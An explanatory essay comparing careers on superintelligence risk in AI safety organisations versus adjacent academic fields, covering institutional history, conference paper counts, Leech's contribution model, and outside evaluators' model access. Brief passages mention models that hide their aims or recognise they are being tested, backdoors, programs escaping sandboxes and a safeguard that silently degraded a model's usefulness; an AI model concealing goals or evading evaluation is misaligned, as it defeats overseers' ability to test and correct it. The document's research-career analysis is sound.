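# Whether to Work on Superintelligence Risk in AI Safety Organisations or in Neighbouring Academic Fields

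## What exactly is being compared?

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists yet, but some companies openly aim to build one, and some researchers think the attempt could end in human extinction or in people permanently losing control of their future. Someone who wants to work on this risk has roughly two options. One is an AI safety organisation, meaning a body or team whose stated purpose is to reduce the risk from advanced AI. The other is a neighbouring academic field, meaning a university discipline that has its own aims but whose methods or experts are relevant to the problem, such as machine learning, computer security, economics, law or philosophy.

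### Why some researchers worry

Developers train a modern AI model on vast amounts of data rather than designing it part by part, and abilities can appear in it without anyone understanding its internal priorities, as Alex Turner, a former safety researcher at Google DeepMind, explained in NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026). Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, is therefore an open problem. An alignment failure is a nuisance in a weak system but might be permanent in one that can outplan the people trying to correct it. The mathematician I. J. Good raised a further concern in 1965, that a machine cleverer than people could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes how this idea stayed theoretical for half a century and then, within a few years,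 became something AI companies pursue.

People who worry about AI risk give very different estimates of it. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Turner puts the chance of extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation at about one in three, a figure he calls intuitive. Other prominent researchers reject such views. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the takeover risk is overblown and regards centralised control of AI as the biggest danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, as reported in Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* More than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. Yet the largest group, 37.9%,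 named malicious use by humans as the main danger of the next ten years, and 69.6% thought superintelligence would need a technological breakthrough first. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that the field has no settled view.

### The workplaces

Some safety organisations are teams inside frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general models. Hubinger, for example, leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, which means looking for ways the company's own alignment methods could fail. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also employ safety researchers, although *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes neither company as mainly focused on safety.

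Other safety organisations are independent nonprofits. Researchers at METR, for instance, design tests of whether a new model could pose a catastrophic risk and run them on systems built by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments have also set up institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, where scientists assess the risks of advanced systems and explain their findings to policymakers. All of these organisations hire research leads, who propose projects and set direction, and research contributors, who carry out the projects and are often software engineers.

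In the neighbouring fields the jobs look like ordinary academic jobs:

- A machine learning professor studies backdoors, hidden triggers that make a trained model misbehave when it meets a particular input.
- A computer security lecturer works out how a program might escape the sealed environment in which its operators run it.
- A labour economist estimates which occupations machines could take over.
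- A legal scholar asks who should pay when an AI system causes damage.
- A philosopher examines what it would mean for a machine to have goals at all.

Most researchers in the neighbouring academic fields would be doing the same work if nobody had ever raised the subject of superintelligence. This is a large part of why they interest people who worry about it, but it also makes it hard to say how much their work helps.

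### How the split arose

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the oldest AI safety organisation in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The nonprofit was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013, when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that aligning such a system would be a problem in itself, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. It did this work outside any university. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on an online effective altruism forum, attributes this to a belief in the early community that academia was not ready to create such a field, and adds that Silicon Valley's liking for start-ups may also have played a part.

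The Future of Humanity Institute took the other route. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it up at Oxford in 2005 with a small part of James Martin's gift of more than £70 million to the university, as Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* recounts. It was meant to bring philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists together on very large questions and protect them from ordinary academic pressures. That protection was limited at first. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of its researchers, recalls that the institute had only three salaried research staff besides Bostrom, that they felt strongly constrained to write papers other academics would recognise as academic, and that they sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Its first major project was an EU-funded study of human enhancement.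 AI became a main subject only after 2009, when a chapter of Bostrom's planned book on existential risk grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Oxford closed the institute in 2024.

The third founding took place in a computer science department. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Its leader, Stuart Russell, had co-written one of the most widely used textbooks on AI, and Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic so focused on the risks. It valued the centre's standing as much as its potential results, and hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure a place for safety work within machine learning as a whole. It gave a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million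 a year and would have a reasonably good reputation.

The split was never complete. Yudkowsky spoke at the Oxford institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, and Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind presented at its 2011 conference on AI. Still, people at such meetings could tell the camps apart for a long time. Conitzer, an academic who works on AI and game theory, remembers three groups at a 2017 meeting in Asilomar, California: the technology industry, academic AI researchers like himself, and futurists. The academics disliked speculation because earlier generations of AI researchers had lost their reputation by promising too much. He finds it much harder to sort people into these groups today.

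### Three choices in one

People are hard to sort partly because the question "academia or a safety organisation?" combines three separate choices. The first is the employer, who pays the salary and can end the contract. The second is the subject. Explicit safety research is done to reduce risk from advanced AI, while adjacent research is done for other purposes but may still help. The third is the professional community, whose members review a person's papers, write their references and judge their work.

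A professor who runs an alignment group, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell does at MIT, is an academic in the first sense. But the group's subject is explicit safety research, and if it works mainly to earn the respect of other safety researchers, it belongs with the safety organisations on the other two counts. Other combinations are just as possible.

| Person | Employer | Subject | Community |
|---|---|---|---|
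| Professor who runs an alignment group | University | Explicit safety research | Mostly safety researchers |
| Professor who studies backdoors in commercial software | University | Adjacent research | Machine learning or security researchers |
| Game theorist who models whether rivals will start self-improving AI | University | Explicit safety research | Other academics |
| Specialist in general software flaws at a government AI institute | Safety organisation | Adjacent research | Security researchers |

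The line between explicit and adjacent research is hard to draw because it depends on what the researchers intend. Two teams could run the same experiment on backdoors, one to protect banks and the other to learn whether a future system might hide its aims. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest definition of the field, on which a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. That definition would cover harms from a biased hiring tool as well as from a rogue superintelligence, and they argue that it doesn't fit how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own field. Explicit safety research, as the term is used here, is narrower because it concerns only advanced AI. Whether work is useful doesn't depend on the label either. 80,000 Hours names interpretability (the study of why a model does what it does),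 adversarial examples (inputs crafted to fool a model) and backdoors as areas where academics do valuable work without calling it safety.

Community is the easiest of the three to overlook, and it may matter most from day to day. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography of the AI safety community by Ahmed and colleagues, who found close-knit networks, a shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. A summary of a talk on the same research at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, describes the community's members as spread across the technology industry, academia and policy organisations. The Oxford institute had chosen its subject freely, but according to Sandberg, outside faculty members sat on its appointment panels, and some hires had to be people whose work the wider academic community could understand.

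### Mixed arrangements

The three choices are separate, so a person can change one and keep the others. One way to do this is a joint post, in which someone holds two positions at once. The Berkeley centre came close to this at its launch, when its named collaborators included professors at Cornell and the University of Michigan as well as a Berkeley psychologist, Tom Griffiths. A professor can also take leave to spend a year or two at a company or government institute while keeping the right to return, which is much less risky than resigning.

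Advisory roles take less time. The Oxford institute appointed outside academics as research associates, among them Robin Hanson, a professor who wrote for the institute's blog and later took it over. A seat on a governing board carries more authority than an advisory role. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde*, 2026).

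For people at the start of a career, 80,000 Hours lists student internships at Google DeepMind, a six-month residency at OpenAI, internships at the Berkeley centre, and the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, which gives participants a mentor. It also lists shared offices in London and Berkeley for independent researchers, who belong to neither side of the comparison. A newer arrangement lets people work inside a company that doesn't employ them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access on the same level as its employees.

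### What a person's choice changes

Suppose a researcher has settled all three questions and has a job offer. The right way to judge the offer is by its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if the researcher takes the job and what would have happened otherwise. This is not the same as how much good the job does, which is the more natural thing to ask.

Two hypothetical applicants, Ana and Ben, want the same post at a safety nonprofit. Ana would produce useful research worth 100 invented units a year there, and Ben would produce 90. If Ana declines, the nonprofit hires Ben, so her acceptance raises its output by only 10 units. The comparison must also include what each would do instead. Ana could take a university post and produce 40 units, and Ben could take a different one and produce 30.

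- If Ana accepts, the total is 100 + 30 = 130.
- If Ana declines, the total is 40 + 90 = 130.

Her decision makes no difference, but small changes in the assumptions change the answer a lot. If Ben would produce only 50 at the nonprofit, the total is 130 if Ana accepts and 90 if she declines, so accepting adds 40. If Ben is as good as before but would leave for unrelated work after a rejection, the totals are 100 and 130, so accepting reduces the total by 30.

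The example has an unstated assumption that nobody else would use the university posts to work on AI risk. That is often reasonable. A nonprofit that loses its first choice hires another safety researcher, but a university department may well hire someone with no interest in the subject. The replacement effect can therefore favour the university even where the work there is less useful. Ana will rarely know how good Ben is or where he would go, so she is guessing at the figures that decide the comparison.

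The same subtraction applies to money. In the discussion under *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a commenter, Steven, suspects that a university given money for an endowed chair in AI safety would spend it on whatever its professors were going to do anyway and add "AGI safety" to the press release. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) He thinks a grant to a particular professor for a particular project is easier to judge on its merits.

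Ana's 100 units cover only the theorems, experiments and methods she produces herself. She might also have an effect through other people, by teaching them, hiring them, advising a government, or persuading a colleague to change topic. Sandberg describes field-building, the organised form of this, as convincing other practitioners that a new topic deserves study, showing that progress is possible, drawing up research agendas, founding organisations and helping to direct funding. Replacement matters here too. If ten students take up AI safety after a lecturer's course and six would have done so anyway, the lecturer has changed four careers, and the gain is only how much better those four students' work is than what they would otherwise have done.

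Neither kind of impact is limited to one kind of employer. MIRI, which began as a research nonprofit, has since 2023 put much of its effort into warning policymakers and the public. Open Philanthropy expected the Berkeley centre to have both kinds of impact, by giving existing safety researchers more time for the subject and by drawing in new ones. Steven's comments show why the two kinds need to be assessed separately. He strongly expects that a given person would get more done at a nonprofit than as a graduate student or professor, but he also thinks it worth trying to persuade the many talented people already in universities to take up the problem.

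## How much of the relevant research comes from outside safety organisations?

Most safety papers at the main machine learning conferences now come from people with no visible tie to a safety organisation. Researchers have argued since at least 2020 about how much this work helps with superintelligence. If outsiders already do much of the useful research, one more researcher at a nonprofit adds less than it seems. If most of their work doesn't address the problem, joining a nonprofit is worth more, and so is encouraging outsiders to work on more relevant questions.

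### Safety papers at the big conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at three yearly conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which accept between 20% and 30% of submissions. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a study posted on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by these conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. The model put each paper into one of four classes: AI safety (here, risks from frontier models and misalignment), truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

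| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | Papers on any subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, which meets later in the year, but the three conferences have similar shares, so the omission probably makes little difference. Four subjects make up nearly three quarters of the safety papers: interpretability (657), alignment training (457), robustness against inputs crafted to fool a model (298), and red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286). A few topics that safety organisations care about are almost absent.

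To see who had backed the papers, the researchers searched the first page and acknowledgments of about 2,300 of them for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, a word of thanks or only a mention. Listed organisations or funders had backed 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019, and 150 (about 16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text the researchers could retrieve. The number of papers with this backing grew thirtyfold, while the number without it grew from 4 to 804.

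Nine papers are too few for a reliable baseline, since a single paper moves the share by 11 percentage points. The totals give a steadier comparison. About 600 of the 2,300 papers are linked to a listed name, so if the researchers applied the same test throughout, the share was about a third before 2026 and has since roughly halved. This is a smaller fall than 5 in 9 to 1 in 6 suggests, but it is based on far more papers.

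A doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam had predicted something like this in *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* (2023). The student argued that public interest in AI risk would bring in new researchers and money, and that most of both would go to universities because most research already happens there. The only evidence at the time was that one Amsterdam faculty member wanted to design a course and four others had started reading about the subject.

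The study does not cleanly separate universities from safety organisations. Its list includes Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, which it credits with leading 46 papers, almost as many as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program (48) and more than Google DeepMind (42). Some of the 804 unlisted papers may also come from companies that are not on the list. Many papers have authors from both kinds of institution. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 safety papers, more than twice as many as they led, because company researchers often co-write or supervise work that others lead.

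The count of 150 organisations is a lower bound. The researchers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would only raise the count to about 167. The missing publications are a more serious problem, because the study leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears. AI companies also publish little of their work on their most advanced models, as a commenter points out under *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, another attempt to count papers. Both gaps make safety organisations look smaller than they are.

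The safety label is also imprecise. The researchers used a language model to classify papers from their titles and abstracts, and the boundary between safety and neighbouring classes such as truthfulness is fuzzy. They wanted to score each paper for its relevance to existential risk, but found that language models do this badly and that people sometimes disagree. So the 8.3% is the share of papers about safety topics, and some of those papers may do nothing to reduce the risk from superintelligence.

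### Other ways of counting

In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks scientific publishing, counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. The conference study counted 215 from 2019 to 2023. Most of the gap comes from coverage, since ETO searched a huge collection of articles from all kinds of publications, and the safety articles it counted were only about 2% of all AI research. The rest comes from ETO's definition of safety research. *How we define AI safety tools* defines it as any research on making AI systems do their job in real conditions with few harmful side effects, which could include a paper on keeping a medical scanner accurate in a new hospital.

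By that definition, the field roughly quadrupled in five years, and Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most articles. Safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. ETO warns that its classifier produces false positives and that its data exclude articles published only in Chinese. The data are useful mainly as an upper limit on what someone could reasonably call safety research.

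*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a narrower collection, built by a former quantitative trader who was new to the field. The project started with about 350 known safety papers and added about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Anthropic's model Claude then picked out and summarised those that were clearly about safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers, and its compiler thinks most of them are not substantive. In the compiler's view, academics aim for novelty and citations, because citations lead to good jobs, and few of their results make a catastrophe less likely.

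This is only an impression, from a compiler who had been in the field for about a month. But people who think more highly of academic work also complain about the noise. *You should go to ML conferences* contains a personal guess that the conferences have two to three times as much relevant safety work as the safety community's own channels, at least on AI built with current methods. But it also says that the useful papers are even harder to find there than on LessWrong.

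### From headcounts to Leech's model

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at "probably around 1,000". *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) gives a figure of a few thousand for the wider group who focus on the most important challenges from AI. Such estimates can easily miss university researchers who work on a relevant problem but call it something else.

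Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, tried to estimate how much this omission matters. In 2017, 80,000 Hours had put the number of people working on AI safety at fewer than 100, and such low estimates had helped convince him that AI safety was the best thing to work on. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), he argued that these estimates were too low because they ignored academics in neighbouring fields.

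Leech first separated out the safety groups, meaning organisations such as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and independent researchers. He thought perhaps a third of their work took place at universities, but he counted it only under the safety groups to avoid double counting. His "academics" are therefore people doing adjacent research. He estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI.

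Only a small part of what those scientists do could help with aligning a very advanced system. Leech wrote that part, the safety-relevant share, as

SR = C × CS × SL + S × SL

where

- C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, meaning making systems better at their tasks;
- S is the share that goes into short-term safety, meaning making present systems safe;
- CS is the share of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety;
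- SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety, meaning the control of far more capable systems.

The first product covers people who set out to improve AI and happen to help with safety. Leech's example is robustness, since a system that breaks when its input is noisy is both unsafe and not very useful. The second product covers people who work on the safety of present systems and produce something that also helps make later ones safe.

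This example uses illustrative inputs, not Leech's own: 90,000 academics, C = 0.9, CS = 0.05, SL = 0.1 and S = 0.02.

- Capabilities work contributes 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0045.
- Short-term safety work contributes 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002.
- SR is therefore 0.0065, and 0.65% of 90,000 is 585 people.

Leech then assumed that a unit of adjacent academic work is 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed directly at the problem, a discount he deliberately set very high. That reduces the 585 people to the equivalent of 117. For comparison, a review of the safety research published in 2019 included about 110 researchers, most of them in or close to the safety groups. Although almost none of the academics are trying to contribute to safety, on these inputs they contribute about as much as the safety groups do.

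The result depends heavily on SL, which multiplies both products. Lowering SL from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the 117 to 12, and raising it to 0.3 increases the 117 to 351. Leech accepted that the relevance of academic work could be close to zero if short-term and long-term safety are different kinds of problem. He had high confidence that the academic contribution was notable but low confidence in any particular estimate. In a later comment, he said the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound.

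He also left out several things that would favour academia, including every discipline except computer science, professors' influence on policy and on their students, and access to government money. He therefore regarded his estimate as a lower bound. But it is a lower bound only if every input is cautious, and nobody has measured the overlaps CS and SL.

### The reply that safety groups do most of the valuable work

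The main objection in the comments came from someone the others call Buck, presumably the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. He thought there was about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions. He thought it more likely that the safety groups did something like 70% of the work, weighted by value, which would imply a discount well above 80%.

If, using the illustrative numbers, 110 people in the safety groups produce 70% of the value, the whole field produces as much as 157 such people would, and the 585 academics account for the remaining 47. Each academic then produces about 0.08 times as much as a person in the safety groups, a discount of about 92%. That is less than half of the value per academic that Leech assumed.

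The 92% discount means little without the estimate of 585 relevant academics, though. If adjacent work overlaps more with safety, with CS = 0.2, S = 0.05 and SL = 0.3, the pool grows to 6,210 and the same 70% implies a discount of more than 99%. Two people could agree about how much academia has contributed and still give very different discounts, because one counts more academics as relevant. The real disagreement is about the 70%, which is Buck's judgement rather than the result of a count.

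Buck did have one piece of evidence, from Leech's own post. To check his model, Leech had listed academic work that turned out to matter for alignment, such as inverse reinforcement learning (working out what someone wants from how they behave) and adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to make it fail). Buck counted nine such items over two decades. Leech himself thought that two pieces of work by the safety groups, both covered in a review of a single year, were more significant than anything on his list. One was about trained models that turn out to pursue goals of their own.

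Leech replied that the nine were just things he had come across and that a specialist could find many more. That is fair, but the comparison is still unsound. A proper test would list the ideas that alignment researchers now rely on and trace where each came from. Leech asked whether anyone knew of such a review, and later said his model would be far more useful with any measure of real productivity in place of headcounts.

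### Does research help if nobody aimed it at the problem?

Buck thought alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else won't help much with its core problems. Leech assumed general research skill and general results carry over fairly well. Other commenters brought up particular fields, which are easier to judge than the overall claim.

Researchers in formal methods, one such field, prove mathematically that a program meets a specification, and several universities have applied their techniques to AI. A commenter objected that nobody can write the specification, because there is no formal definition of recognising a kitten, let alone of being aligned or not manipulating people. If so, even excellent academic tools can't be used to prove that an AI is aligned until someone supplies a definition, which is the kind of work safety researchers were already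 attempting.

Explainability is a harder case for Leech because its stated purpose sounds relevant. A commenter who deployed AI models in hospital radiology clinics believed that more than 90% of the work on explaining AI decisions had very little value for understanding how models work inside. He thought most of it aimed to make users trust a system and often failed to test whether they did or should. The conference study classed explainability separately from safety, so its 657 interpretability papers probably include less of this work than a broader count would, though they may still include some.

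Another objection is that the formula ignores side effects. With the illustrative inputs, more than two thirds of the academic contribution comes from people working on capabilities, who also make AI more powerful and so may bring the danger closer. One commenter argued that nearly all of the safety groups' work helps safety more than capabilities, while most mainstream research is neutral or does the opposite. If the formula included these effects, a large part of the 585 might count as zero or negative.

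The formula also adds everyone's work together as if one kind could replace another. This is sometimes true: if two methods of supervising a powerful system would each be enough, it doesn't matter much that one has few researchers. But another commenter pointed out that several parts of the problem may all be necessary. If a safe system has to be both robust and aligned, a thousand academics working on robustness can't make up for a shortage of people working on alignment. In that case, the number of people working on the most neglected necessary part matters more than Leech's total, and a career adviser would send people to that part whatever the total was.

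There are also arguments on Leech's side. One commenter expected progress on fundamental mathematical and philosophical questions to come by luck, from people with academic freedom who happen to have the right pieces of knowledge. The commenter thought that making a particular advanced system safe would fall to the engineers building it, since even the Wright brothers could not have told anyone how to make a modern jet safe. On this view, academia is strong on fundamental questions and weak on the safety of particular systems, so the same discount should not be applied to its work on both.

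Academia also benefits from its size. A commenter on the 2023 post that predicted academic safety research would grow expected most of it to be about near-term problems or flawed in ways the safety community would quickly notice. But the commenter added that 0.05% of it might be critical to the hardest part of alignment. That share of ETO's 45,000 articles is about 22 papers in six years, which would be a valuable contribution if anyone could find them. The same share of the 804 unlisted conference papers of 2026 is less than one paper.

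Academics' choice of topic also depends on what they can publish. Another commenter on the 2023 post argued that a paper in a serious computer science venue needs either a demonstration that something works or a theory that explains a known effect. Students and their supervisors need such publications, so they tend to choose problems in existing systems, such as stopping a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb. The commenter could not imagine a dissertation on aligning a fully autonomous agent with the interests of all humans. The conference study can't show whether this is still true, because its safety class covers both kinds of work.

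### The same dispute with the 2026 papers

Both sides of the comparison have grown a great deal since Leech wrote. 80,000 Hours' estimate of roughly 1,000 researchers is about nine times the 2019 figure of 110, and safety's share of conference papers is about twelve times what it was in 2020. The definitions differ, so this is only a rough check, but it gives no reason to think that either side has grown much faster than the other.

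Counting papers also gives a version of Leech's sum that doesn't need his overlap terms. In 2026 there were 804 safety papers without a listed organisation or funder and 150 with one, or about 5.4 to 1. The illustrative example had 585 academics and 110 safety researchers, or 5.3 to 1. The similarity is a coincidence, but it means Leech's discount and Buck's give almost the same split as before. The table counts each paper with a listed organisation or funder as one unit and applies different discounts to the rest.

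| Discount on the 804 other papers | What they are then worth | Share of total value from the 150 listed papers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 724 papers | 17% |
| 80% (Leech) | 161 papers | 48% |
| 92% (implied by Buck's reply) | 64 papers | 70% |
| 98% | 16 papers | 90% |

The 10% and 98% come from a commenter, signed as Vojta, who asked how much less useful research becomes when the researcher doesn't know that AI might pose an existential risk. He guessed perhaps 10%, but would not have been much surprised by 98%.

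There is some reason to prefer the smaller discounts for these papers. Leech's 80% was for people who were not trying to solve the problem, and a language model had already judged all 804 papers to be about risks from frontier models or misalignment. Some of the researchers behind them are surely doing explicit safety research without a listed employer or funder. However, the table omits work that safety organisations never send to a conference, which may include some of their best. It also weights all papers within each group equally, although a few papers in any field usually matter far more than the rest.

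Vojta did not think a large discount was a reason to ignore academia. If research loses most of its value when its authors have the wrong aim, there is a lot to gain from changing the aim. Cutting the discount on the 804 papers from 98% to 80% would add the equivalent of about 145 papers a year, nearly as many as the 150 backed by a listed organisation or funder.

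## What research does each place make possible?

Company safety teams usually have the best access to the newest models. A team that can watch a new system while it trains can run studies that a university group with a few processors and a downloaded model can't. Universities give researchers more freedom to choose their subject. Nonprofits and government institutes depend heavily on what companies agree to show them.

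### Access to models

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out several levels of access that researchers can have to a model. With black-box access, they can only give the model inputs and study its outputs. White-box access adds the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and the activations (the numbers it computes while handling an input). Grey-box access lies between the two. Outside-the-box access is separate and covers material such as source code, training data and the company's own test results. Outsiders often get only black-box access, and the developer decides whether they get access at all.

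Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model would hide its aims. With black-box access, the tester can try thousands of prompts and find nothing, which doesn't show much if the model can tell it is being tested. With white-box access, the tester can also look for signs of concealment inside the model or retrain it to bring the behaviour out. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that white-box access allows the most accurate evaluations but carries the greatest security risk, because an outsider who can see a model's internals can copy it more easily. Developers can reduce the risk by having evaluators work on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers.

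*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, lists five ways outsiders can fall behind a company's own staff. A company may never release its best model, release it late, restrict it with safeguards, charge too much for heavy use, or refuse to let outsiders fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes). The post describes non-release as the most serious of these, and it expresses doubt that safeguards matter much yet. Some commenters disagreed, including one who said safeguards against cyberattacks had become a huge problem for their work on AI control, which means keeping a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that silently made it less useful for building frontier language models, and some safety researchers couldn't tell whether their own work would trigger it. Anthropic made the safeguard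 visible within days.

A commenter on the same post distinguished between using a model to speed up research and studying the model itself. Academics are now fairly well placed to speed up their research with models. OpenAI has promised 100,000 scientists free use of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro by the end of 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Experts Warn OpenAI's Free AI for 100,000 Scientists*. But the weights stay closed, so the offer does little to help researchers study how the model works internally.

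University researchers can get full white-box access to open-weight models without anyone's permission, because anyone can download them. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, by the nonprofit METR, lists METR's evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement, whereas METR evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with the companies. However, a finding about an open model may not hold for a more capable closed one.

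Government institutes can lose access to models for reasons unrelated to their research. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 to test before its release. Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back further models until US authorities had tested them (cited in ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). By October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Its agreements with developers are voluntary, so it could lose access again.

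Some nonprofits have recently gained much more access to the companies. In October 2026 six METR researchers received employee-level access at Anthropic, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The following month OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on what they are assessing, they can get checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code and training data, and can talk to the engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but said they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

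A job at a company doesn't guarantee access either. A commenter on the access post warned safety staff that their employer might not be the leading company when safety work matters most, and that even the leading company might restrict its best model to a small group of employees.

### Time, computing power and engineering help

Outside testers often have to work very fast. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the dates. METR did most of its reported work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week and had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch. That is enough time to run tests prepared in advance, but rarely enough to notice something odd, think of an explanation and design a new experiment to check it.

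*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) describes a survey in which researchers who study foundation models, the large general models behind most current AI products, reported a median project length of 123 days. Apollo's team at OpenAI has about the same, four months. A professor can stay with one question for much longer, although teaching and administration take up part of the week. In 2022, after about a year as an assistant professor at Cambridge, the AI safety researcher David Krueger reported that teaching had taken less work than he expected and marking more.

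The difference in computing power is larger. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the processors that run AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent more from a cloud provider. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. A university group therefore can't train a frontier model to study how its aims change during training. It can analyse finished models, experiment on small ones, and work on theory.

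More computing power doesn't reliably lead to better research. The foundation-model survey found only a modest correlation between the number of GPUs and citations, and a stronger one between total processing speed and citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases its conclusion on papers from leading language-processing conferences. These findings are compatible, since well-equipped institutions may also attract stronger researchers. Citations are a poor measure of whether a paper makes a catastrophe less likely.

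Engineering help is harder to measure. The same survey found a median of four contributors per project. Commenting on Krueger's 2022 account of academic life, someone from DeepMind agreed that companies favour larger group projects than universities do. Krueger suspected that big models are clunky to use even for insiders, but the commenter mostly disagreed, because employees can reuse colleagues' tools for common tasks. A doctoral student may have to build the same tools alone, and has little reason to maintain them once the paper is out. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, compared papers and their code in four areas of AI and found that teams of academics and industry researchers had more success with their papers and code than purely academic teams. The mixed teams also leaned towards industry's questions and practices, so the help may influence what an academic studies.

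### Choosing the question and publishing the answer

Krueger thought that a graduate student with the right supervisor could have almost total freedom in academia. He also assumed that a company's leadership directs its large projects, but the DeepMind commenter called this mostly false. Neither offered evidence beyond personal experience. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) offers some broader evidence. It describes academic research as covering a wider range of content than industry's, and it found that papers needing a lot of computing power cite academic work less than other papers do. An academic who chooses an unusual question may therefore have more trouble reaching the people who build large models.

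Nonprofits that evaluate models can choose their methods but have less say over the subject. OpenAI describes the independent testing it supports as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods to a particular capability. In its current work at OpenAI, Apollo will assess four agreed claims, including that training did not reward the model for working against its developers. Goodfire's part of the project is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This arrangement is probably a good way to get findings used, but it leaves less room for questions that no company has thought to ask.

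The freedom to publish varies between agreements. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual safeguards and access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Under Apollo's newer and better terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

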